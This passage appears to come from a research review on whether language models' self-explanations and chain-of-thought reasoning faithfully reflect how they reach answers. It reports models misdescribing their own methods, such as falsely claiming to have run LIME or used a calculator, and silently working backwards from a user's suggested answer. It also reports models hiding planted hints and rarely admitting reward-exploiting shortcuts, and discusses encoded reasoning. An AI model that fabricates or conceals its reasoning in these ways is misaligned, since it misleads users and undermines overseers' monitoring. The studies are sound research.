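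The external methods have an advantage because they alter the records and rerun the model many times. One of them, CERTA, builds its edits from changes that have already reversed an answer, so its perfect success rate is expected. The model had to write its answer and explanation in one go, without testing anything. The comparison is still useful for deciding which explanation to rely on, but it doesn't measure how much information a model has about its own decisions.

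The researchers also varied the prompt, using a plain version, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with ten worked examples. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between the scores under two different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, while for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. Some of this change could be legitimate, because a model that reasons in steps may really weigh the fields differently. But it would be odd for the importance of a product's name to depend so heavily on the wording of the instructions.

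### Asking a model how it chose its scores

The researchers then asked each model, in the same conversation, to describe precisely how it had arrived at its scores, using formulas. They collected 20 replies from each model.

ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, and gave the formula for weighting the altered inputs and the equation for the fitted sum. In several replies, though, it described its scores as "illustrative placeholders" or said they came from a simple rule. Llama named a different method almost every time, including word embeddings, counts of shared words and a variant of SHAP. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME, but said it had not run the full method. Under the rule it described, a field's score was positive if the two records disagreed on it and negative if they agreed, and its size depended on how useful that field generally is for telling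 products apart.

These replies are algorithm descriptions of how the model produced a decision-factor attribution. A model might score the fields correctly but describe its scoring method incorrectly, or it might make the scores up and accurately report that it did.

ChatGPT-5's claim to have run LIME is easy to reject, because LIME requires reruns on altered records and none took place. Claude's claim is harder to judge. The study calls Claude's replies the most transparent, and they were consistent and modest, but a consistent account can be wrong. Researchers could test part of Claude's account by checking whether fields that disagreed got positive scores. Even if they did, the rule Claude gave might match the scores without having produced them, just as carrying a 1 fits the answer to 36 + 59.

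The question may have encouraged some of the false detail, because it asked for formulas as if they existed, and ChatGPT-5 supplied some. The study concludes that the models' failure to follow a principled procedure is a root cause of their unreliable scores. Sixty replies are not enough to establish that, and a network could in principle rank features accurately without following a procedure it can describe.

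### Training on one-word explanations

Doi and colleagues tried to improve such reports by training the two Tulu 2 models on 50,000 example explanations. They treated the word with the greatest measured influence as the correct explanation. They also mixed in 10,000 examples of the models' original training data so that the models wouldn't forget other skills.

Models were trained separately on three forms of explanation: naming the most important word, redacting it from the text, or replacing one word to reverse the answer. An explanation counted as faithful if the change it implied altered the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of faithful explanations from the larger model, with 13 billion parameters, before and after training.

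| Form of explanation | Sentiment of short posts | Relation between two sentences | Topic of news headlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redact the word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Replace a word | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Most scores rose, though two fell slightly. After training, the model scored 25.5%, close to the maximum of about 30% for naming a single word. That maximum is the score of the most influential word. With only two possible answers, if redacting that word doesn't change the answer, redacting any other single word won't either. Before training, the model had scored less than half the maximum.

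Training the models only to give correct answers had little effect on their explanations, and often made them worse. The benefits of training on explanations carried over to other tasks to some extent. A model that had learned to name important words for sentiment improved by 7 points on pairs of sentences and 4 points on headlines. It also got better at redacting and replacing words without being trained to. But models that had learned to redact or replace words struggled when the task changed.

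Doi and colleagues did not test whether the models had learned about themselves in particular. The training might instead have taught them which words tend to influence models of their kind. This explanation would be more likely if training on another model's influential words worked equally well.

### How people compare

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people know their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes don't notice something that influenced them, or notice it without realising it had an effect. On this view, they explain themselves by picking whichever cause seems plausible.

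Nisbett and Wilson supported this with cases where outside observers gave the same reasons as the participants who had made the decision. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review selective and this comparison confounded. For example, observers and participants could agree because both are right.

Later work compares the weights people state with the weights implied by their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two rental homes, or between two films, that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average within-person correlation between stated and implied weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists and others in the field,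 given a description of the task with homes, predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

Participants could have inferred the weights from their own choices, so Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were still lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People seem to have known something about their decisions that their choices didn't reveal.

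Participants were less accurate at describing their procedure. Some people weigh all the attributes, while others take shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important one. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, if any, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Like models, people can correctly identify which factors mattered while misreporting how they combined them.

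The way people combine attributes also affects the measurement. Only 40% of participants fitted the standard model, in which people add up all the weighted attributes, but studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone did. Morris and colleagues think those studies therefore misjudged how much people knew. Plunkett and colleagues made the same assumption in their regression. It suits the preferences they instilled, because their customers did add up the attributes, but it may suit the models' own preferences less well.

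Plunkett and colleagues say their trained models are about as accurate as people, whose highest correlation they put at roughly 0.80. The comparison is only approximate, because 0.80 is an average over individuals, while the models' figures pool all customers and attributes. When Morris and colleagues pooled their data on people, the relationship was weaker, at 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films, which is roughly the same range as the trained models. But the models needed examples of accurate reports to reach that range. Before that training, their reports about their own preferences reached only 0.46 and 0.40.

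### Why the results differ

Much of the contrast comes from what each test counts as success. A correlation gives credit for being roughly right, while a counterfactual has to land on the correct side of a line. Suppose a model choosing between flats gives natural light a weight of 80 and noise a weight of −40, but reports 60 and −50. It has the right signs and the right order. Now let flat A have 0.3 more light than flat B, on the scale the regression uses. The model will prefer A until A is noisier by

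80 × 0.3 / 40 = 0.6.

According to the reported weights, the preference should reverse at

60 × 0.3 / 50 = 0.36.

If the model says "I would have chosen B if A had been 0.4 noisier", it will be wrong, because the real score still favours A by 24 − 16 = 8. The same level of self-knowledge would appear fairly accurate in the experiment with Macbeth but fail the test in the one with o3.

The tests also measure different things. Plunkett and colleagues inferred a policy from 50 or 100 choices and averaged ten reports of it, which removes a lot of noise. The other studies check explanations of single answers, where a truthful report can fail the test if inputs are redundant, as the hint and the answer sheet are.

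The number of factors the model has to choose from also matters. GPT-4o received a list of the five attributes that could matter and only had to give each a number. In the work on matching records, the models' explanations were clearly worse on one artificial dataset with 105 fields in each record. People normally ask a chatbot to explain itself without listing the possible reasons, which is probably closer to the harder case.

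Claude 4.6 and ChatGPT-5, which came out well after GPT-4o, still often gave unreliable scores for the fields of a record. But no study here gives the same models all of these tests, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results is due to the model, the task or the measure. Researchers could next ask the models with instilled preferences to give counterfactuals. Since researchers know the approximate weights, they could calculate where each choice should reverse and measure how far off the model's answer is.

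### Omission, false weight and the expected reason

Explanations in open-ended answers often leave out a factor that mattered. In the best-known experiments on such omissions, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The experiment with Macbeth could hardly detect an omission, because the prompt named every attribute and the researchers discarded replies that skipped one. Its correlations therefore provide little evidence of whether GPT-4o would have mentioned ceiling height if the prompt had not named it.

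A model can also name the right factor but give it the wrong weight. The reported weight may be too large or too small, or it may have the wrong sign, which would make Macbeth appear to like the high ceilings he avoids. A counterfactual can similarly suggest the wrong threshold. o3's statement that it would have predicted a high price for a house with four floors and 10,000 square feet is correct, but a reader might conclude that the house needed to be that big.

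Inaccurate explanations are most convincing when the model gives the reason people in its culture would expect. A lender's model that relies on the postcode may cite income and debts, because those are the usual reasons for refusing a loan. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do much the same. The September 2026 study may hint at this in models, since its rationale-based edits looked more human but were often less faithful.

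When a model explains a choice by giving the reason people would expect, it is hard to detect because that reason is often true. If a model has learned from people that spacious flats are desirable, it will probably choose spacious flats and also say that space matters, so it will get a perfect score on a test of ordinary preferences. To tell whether it can identify its own preferences, researchers need cases where the usual reason is wrong, such as choosing for a customer who wants a small, dark flat with low ceilings.

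## Whether the steps in a reasoning narrative produce the answer

A model's report of how heavily it weighted floor area or ceiling height can only describe its choices. A reasoning narrative written after the answer can likewise only describe or justify it, but a model that writes the narrative first can use it to work out the answer.

Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) distinguishes thinking aloud during a task from recalling one's thoughts later. People who think aloud say what is currently on their minds, and Ericsson and Simon argued that this need not change the course of their thinking. When people recall their thoughts later, they may leave some out or fill the gaps with guesses.

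A model that reasons before it answers writes out its reasoning as it works, like someone thinking aloud. But its words also become input to every later forward pass, so in that respect it is more like someone doing a sum on paper, who reads the figures she has written and uses them in the next step.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that steps written before an answer don't necessarily affect the answer. They call reasoning post hoc if the network had already determined its answer before writing the steps.

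### Two paths to the answer

A causal graph shows which things can affect which others. For a model that reasons before it answers, the graph has two paths:

- question → written steps → answer
- question → answer

In the loan example, the first path runs from the application to the written ratio of 0.5 and then to "Declined". The second path includes everything the network works out from the application without relying on the written words. Both paths can operate at once, and how much each contributes to the answer may vary between questions.

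Some problems are hard to solve by the direct path alone. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of converting the hexadecimal number 66666 to decimal. A model may not be able to do this in one forward pass, but it can work through the conversion in writing, state that the result is 419,430 and refer back to that number later. Writing also lets early layers use results from late layers. This can't happen within a single pass, which goes through the layers once, in order, but after the model writes a result down, the next pass can read it from the first layer onwards.

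We should therefore expect a model to depend on its written steps more when a problem is too hard for it to solve silently.

### Cutting, replacing and corrupting the text

Lanham and colleagues tested this dependence by altering a model's reasoning and asking for the answer again. Their 175-billion-parameter model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. It wrote 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each. Researchers still use the tests, but the numbers are mainly of historical interest because long reasoning traces have since become common.

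In the first test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer at that point. They plotted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the full text, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that cutting the text never changed the answer. The table shows this area for five of the eight tasks, along with the same measure for a test that inserts errors.

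| Task | Area when cut short | Area with an inserted error | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

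The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% on the two science tasks in the table. On the logic questions, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so reasoning can affect answers without making them much better.

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning text is removed, the text wasn't necessary. But the model may still have used the text when it was present, even if it could have reached the answer another way. A changed answer is also ambiguous. Models almost always state their conclusion in the last few sentences of the reasoning, so cutting those sentences may only remove a conclusion that the model would have copied.

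*LIFT* (2025) uses a finer version of this test, which measures how much less probable the answer becomes when step *i* and everything after it are missing:

drop(*i*) = log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question, steps before *i*).

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, its natural log drops by about 1.1. This drop reflects the removal of step *i* and all the later steps together, so it doesn't show how much step *i* contributed by itself. Cutting the text does leave only the model's own words. An edited step may be unnatural or inconsistent with the surrounding text, which can affect the model's output for reasons unrelated to its reasoning.

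Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Reasoning gives the network more forward passes before it answers, and it might use these for computation that doesn't depend on what the words say. The dots produced no gain in accuracy, so extra passes alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. The network might still do such computation while it writes meaningful sentences. Zaman and Srivastava use a variant in which a single "..." replaces the whole text. If the answer changes, the text affected it, but the test can't separate the effect of the steps from that of the stated conclusion because it removes both.

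The wording of the reasoning might also contain a code that helps the model but that readers can't see. To test this, Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model then continued from the reworded text. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, so the exact wording probably didn't matter.

In the error-insertion test, a mistaken sentence replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning, and the model continued from there. One problem stated that 30% of a fictional population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The mistaken sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The correct answer, 7.2%, was listed and slightly closer to 6%, and the question still contained the 24% figure.

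When an error inserted into a reasoning step changes the answer, the answer clearly depended on that step. When the answer stays the same, the model may have noticed the error and corrected it later in its reasoning. The test would count this as ignoring the reasoning, although checking earlier steps is a good use of reasoning. The test can also overstate how much the model normally relies on its reasoning, if the model trusts the inserted error over knowledge it would otherwise have used.

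On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters was more likely than the one with 175 billion to change its answer after reasoning. Lanham and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully. It could also mean that larger models can answer more of these questions without reasoning. In addition problems, the answer also depended less on the reasoning when the sums were easier.

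Cutting a narrative short is a fairly weak test of whether that particular narrative is faithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compared several methods on five datasets of narratives already labelled faithful or unfaithful. With Qwen3, the truncation test's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.505 to 0.722, and on two of the datasets it was barely above chance, which is 0.5. Some of the labels may be wrong, however.

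### Removing a step from the weights

Deleting a statement such as "copper conducts electricity" from a model's reasoning does not remove the fact from its weights, so the model may still retrieve it and give the same answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove such facts from the weights in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*.

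In one test, researchers split a model's reasoning narrative into sentences. For each sentence, they briefly train a separate copy of the model to assign lower probability to the sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, while keeping its predictions for sentences from other questions close to the original model's. They then ask each copy to answer the question without writing any reasoning. If at least one copy gives a different answer from the original model, they count the narrative as faithful.

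The experiment covered four models, including two versions of Llama 3, and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model and the questions, 22% to 71% of narratives passed. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, this pass rate was higher than the rate with inserted errors. The copies still gave the original answer to about 95% or more of the other questions sampled, so the training had not damaged them much in general.

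However, the two pass rates measure different things. The altered copy answers without writing anything, so the unlearning test measures the direct path from question to answer. A changed answer suggests that the knowledge in the sentence supports the answer the model would give without reasoning, but it doesn't show that writing the sentence had any effect. Tutek and colleagues also include only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. This excludes the cases where writing the steps changed the answer, which are the clearest examples of reasoning that affects it.

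They suggest that an answer might survive because the unlearning failed, because the model had another valid route to the answer, or because the narrative was unfaithful. They therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. But some narratives may pass by accident, since training a model to forget one fact about copper could weaken related facts that the sentence never mentions. Longer narratives also get more chances to pass, because one influential sentence is enough.

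People's ratings of how well each sentence supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that sentence.

### Separating the direct effect from the effect through the text

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate, in this case the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives answer B a probability of 0.2. Experimenters add a cue to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and the probability rises to 0.8. They then keep the cue but replace the model's reasoning with what it wrote without the cue, and the probability falls to 0.3.

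| | Reasoning from the run without the cue | Reasoning from the run with the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt without the cue | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Prompt with the cue | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The effects are

- total effect: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6
- direct effect: 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1
- effect through the text: 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Most of the cue's influence therefore depends on how it changed the written reasoning. If a model chose B because of the cue alone, its probability of answering B would be close to 0.8 whichever text it was given.

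Zaman and Srivastava calculate the effect through the text differently, by putting the reasoning from the run with the cue into the prompt without the cue. In this example, that gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. This and the direct effect add up to 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the total. The missing 0.1 is an interaction, because the cue adds more when the reasoning already favours B. The text's share of the total is 83% by the first method and 67% by the second, so a study that reports a percentage should give the formula.

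The analysis covered narratives that did not mention the cue, from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions. When the cue was a professor's opinion, its effect through the text was clearly different from zero for every model and question set, and often about as large as its direct effect. When the cue was a metadata tag that gave the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. The effect through the text was generally larger when the cue was a pattern of black squares that marked the right options in earlier examples.

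The larger Qwen3-32B reasons at length before it answers. When the cue was a metadata tag, its reasoning instead made the suggested answer less likely.

Mediation analysis has to combine prompts with reasoning that the model would not normally write for them. In the example, the 0.3 comes from a prompt that recommends B followed by an argument for something else, and the model may just follow the more recent text. The analysis also treats the narrative as one block. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", that sentence might account for most of the 0.5 and the earlier steps for very little. Researchers could check this by removing the conclusion from both versions of the text.

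### When the answer is already fixed

Some 2026 studies look for the point at which the answer stops depending on further reasoning. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on a model's activations from before it began to reason, and also steered the activations (pushed them in a chosen direction). They conclude that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning.

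In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied three models that write long reasoning traces: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B. The tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, forced the model to answer and recorded its confidence *p*ᵢ. They called the sentence with the largest increase in confidence, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁, the commitment boundary.

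The model's confidence in its answer usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary often came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning for gemma-4-26B, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The remaining text often included hedging and rechecking, but confidence stayed high.

The text before the boundary seems to matter more. In some traces, gpt-oss-20b was confident of a different answer before it reached its final one. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. The researchers also changed numbers at random in the model's reasoning about problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

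| Numbers changed | Change before the boundary | Change after the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. That seems too strong, because changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases. The comparison between earlier and later text is also uneven. The model still had the intact earlier text when the researchers changed the later numbers. But when they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no chance to correct the errors.

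A useful check may also leave the answer unchanged. For example, adding up a bill a second time is useful even if the total is the same, because a mistake could have been found. To distinguish checking from padding, researchers could insert an error before the boundary, have the model write the rest of its reasoning again and see whether it finds the error.

These results cover only questions where reasoning helped. The researchers left out traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. On easier questions, the answer would probably be determined earlier.

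### Testing one step at a time

A changed answer is stronger evidence if researchers can predict what it will change to. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used made-up facts to make such predictions. Suppose the prompt states that Blick's teacher is Dorn, that Dorn's neighbour is Pell and that Vask's neighbour is Rumo. Asked to name the neighbour of Blick's teacher, the model should write "Dorn" as a step and answer "Pell". The researchers then replace the activations at the written word "Dorn" with those from a run in which the teacher was Vask. If the model uses this step, it should now answer "Rumo".

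The problems needed between two and six such steps. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations at layer 8 produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were inserted at a random place. Changing the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer 83% of the time, which is a rough upper limit on the score one could expect. Most of the written steps therefore affected the answer in the way their content suggested.

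The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.8%. Its score fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems, while the larger model's score barely changed with the number of steps. One might expect the opposite if models simply relied on writing more as problems became harder. The smaller model may be losing track of its own steps.

Editing the word in the text had a larger effect, changing Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. The gap between the two methods was 20.2 percentage points for two-step problems and 6.6 for six-step problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps. But their own method might understate it. When they replace activations at layer 8, the word "Dorn" is still in the text, and later tokens can attend to it in earlier layers, which can't happen when the text itself is edited.

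These lookup problems are also a favourable case, because the model was instructed to write each intermediate result. A narrative about whether to approve a loan contains many sentences that don't correspond to one particular fact.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared the internal features that models use with and without reasoning, and copied features from a run with reasoning into one without it. This made correct answers to mathematics problems more likely in Pythia-2.8B, but had no reliable effect in a model with 70 million parameters. The features in the larger model can therefore help to produce the answer, but this doesn't show that the written reasoning describes what those features do.

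Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, instead removed the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Across five models and four sets of questions, removing these features lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing other active features. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average effect 54% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The important features also did not always appear in the written reasoning.

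The researchers measured the features at the point where the model gives its answer, and used only cases where the two answers matched. Some of the shared features may therefore represent the answer itself, and those would be important however the model reached that answer.

### How the choice of cases affects the scores

Researchers often analyse only the questions that a model answers correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that this can bias the results. Let *C* be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let *A* be 1 if the answer changes appropriately when someone alters a step. The score for correct answers then differs from the score for all answers by

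gap = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if correct answers tend to go with appropriate changes.

Suppose there are 50 easy and 50 hard problems. The model answers 90% of the easy ones correctly and responds appropriately to an altered step in 80% of them. For the hard ones, the figures are 30% and 40%. Within each group, answering correctly is unrelated to responding appropriately. Over all 100 problems, the model responds appropriately in 60%. Of the 60 problems it answers correctly, 45 are easy and 15 are hard, so the rate among them is (45 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.4) / 60 = 70%. Excluding wrong answers raises the rate by 10 percentage points because most of the excluded problems are hard.

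Pan and Pan measured the real gap on 1,000 arithmetic tasks, where a program could calculate the right answer after any change. Counting only correct answers made GLM-5.3's score 7.4 points too high, and the gap was positive for all four model deployments they tested. Differences in the number of operations accounted for about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap. Pan and Pan recommend counting all answers, including wrong ones, when researchers can tell how they should change.

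This objection applies to the lookup problems, because Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane kept only runs with a correct answer in the right format. That left 224 of 250 runs for Qwen3-4B but only 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B, so the score of 54.8% describes less than half of the smaller model's runs. If the bias is in the same direction as in arithmetic, the real difference between the two models is larger than it seems.

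Other rules for selecting cases create different biases. Tutek and colleagues kept questions where reasoning made no difference to the answer, while Scalena and colleagues kept those where it made a large difference. Their percentages are not directly comparable because they describe different kinds of question.

### Steps that affect the answer but misdescribe the computation

Even a step that clearly affects the answer may be a false description of how the model arrived at that step. Lindsey and colleagues found examples when they used attribution graphs to trace three written calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

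In the first example, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which fits what it wrote. In the second example, it needed the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The model seems to have made the value up, though the method could have missed some computation, such as a tendency to guess values that are common for cosines.

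In the third, the model needed the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed the model working backwards from the user's answer by dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

The interventions supported this account. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new answer. In the square root problem, the model kept the correct value whatever the user suggested. Lindsey and colleagues chose these problems with a clear idea of what they might find, and their graphs don't show why the model used the user's answer at all.

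If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.76, so someone who checked the calculation to one decimal place would find that 0.8 was right. Altering the text would not expose the problem either. If someone changed the written 0.8 to 0.2, the model would probably multiply 0.2 by 5 and give a different answer. The same is likely true of the square root and the made-up cosine. The written value can affect the answer in all three cases, but the text accurately describes how the model got that value only for the square root.

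A step can affect the answer even if it misdescribes the computation that produced it, because later forward passes can use the words however earlier passes arrived at them. For example, a model can use a number in the next line of a calculation whether it computed that number, guessed it or copied it from the user.

A step can also affect the answer through something other than its meaning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoded reasoning, in which ordinary-looking text hides information that the model uses, from rationalisation, in which the text justifies an answer the model has already reached. Deleting encoded reasoning would change the answer, but a reader would learn the wrong reasons from it. Rewording the text while preserving its meaning is a better test for encoded reasoning than deleting it.

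Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look for undisclosed influences within the reasoning itself. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that would be enough to justify it. They then measure how much the model also depends on the rest of the earlier text. In simplified form, the two quantities are

- stated support: log p(step | question, supporting steps) − log p(step | question)
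- other dependence: log p(step | question, all earlier steps) − log p(step | question, supporting steps).

Suppose a step has a probability of 0.1 given only the question, 0.6 given the question and the step's stated supporting steps, and 0.9 given everything before it. The stated support is log 6, or about 1.79, and the other dependence is log 1.5, or about 0.41. About 18% of the total comes from text other than the stated supporting steps. Some of this dependence may be harmless, since earlier sentences also make a particular notation or phrase more likely.

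In mathematics and multi-step questions, the model tended to be less certain about answers with more of this other dependence, but those answers were not consistently more likely to be wrong.

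## Why an unmentioned hint does not settle whether the reasoning is faithful

Shortening, corrupting or unlearning a model's reasoning can show whether the answer depended on it. But much of the evidence that written reasoning is unfaithful comes from an experiment that changes the question instead.

### How the planted-cue test works

Experimenters add a hint to the prompt so that they know one cause of the answer, then check whether the model reports it.

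1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint towards another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the case only if the answer switches to B.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. A second language model, called the judge, usually does this.

The result is

mention rate = switched cases whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched cases.

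Studies usually call the remaining cases unfaithful.

The third step is meant to ensure that the hint caused the answer, but answers can also change for other reasons. Suppose that, on 100 questions with four options each, the hint changes 16 answers to B and another 12 answers change at random. About four of those 12 will also land on B. A model that reported the hint every time it had an effect would score 16 out of 20, and the test would count the other four cases as unfaithful. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by using hard mathematics questions whose whole-number answers a model is very unlikely to guess.

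The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, the researchers biased prompts by suggesting an answer or by arranging the worked examples so that their answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their explanations did not mention the bias.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit such hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

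### Results on newer models

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and more explicit versions of the same six hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Rates of mentioning the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters predicted them poorly.

Young scored the cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program counted reasoning as faithful if it contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and passed the rest to three other judges. The table gives the percentage of switched cases that each method counted as faithful.

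| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then three judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A metadata tag contains it | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

For the professor's hint, the mention rate depends heavily on what counts as a mention. Nearly all the reasoning referred to the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of it as relying on him. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, although Young says that the ranking of models is stable across the two.

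DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis, almost twice the 39% from 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possibly updates to the model contributed to the difference. The 39% is therefore hard to treat as a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1.

Most such tests put the hint in the user's message, but a model working as an agent may instead learn what the user wants from emails or notes it reads through a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared the two situations in 15 open-weight models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. One scenario included cues about the user's politics and concerned a county board's vote on resettling refugees. They counted a case as reported only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference.

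Every model reported this less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as an email chain. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same pattern. Ordinary hint tests may therefore overstate how often agents mention such cues.

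### Which claim the test checks

The planted-cue test checks whether a reasoning narrative contains a complete decision-factor attribution, or at least one that includes the hint. It doesn't check whether the written steps produced the answer, because it leaves those steps unchanged. It also doesn't check whether the steps describe the network's internal procedure. Gema and colleagues say that their measure does not test whether the reasoning caused the answer.

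An invented example from METR shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A clue in the prompt reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that in a dream it had to multiply 8 by 2. It gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The arithmetic led to the answer, but the model's account of where the arithmetic came from is false. METR calls this reasoning unfaithful under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, but faithful under a relaxed definition, which only requires the text to show every major step.

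METR then tested 131 clues of varying difficulty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. In one clue, the answer was the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Some clues were too hard for the models to use without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three where the model plausibly hid both the steps and the clue. By the strict definition, the models were still not reliably faithful even on hard clues, because they often wrote out the necessary steps without acknowledging that these came from a clue.

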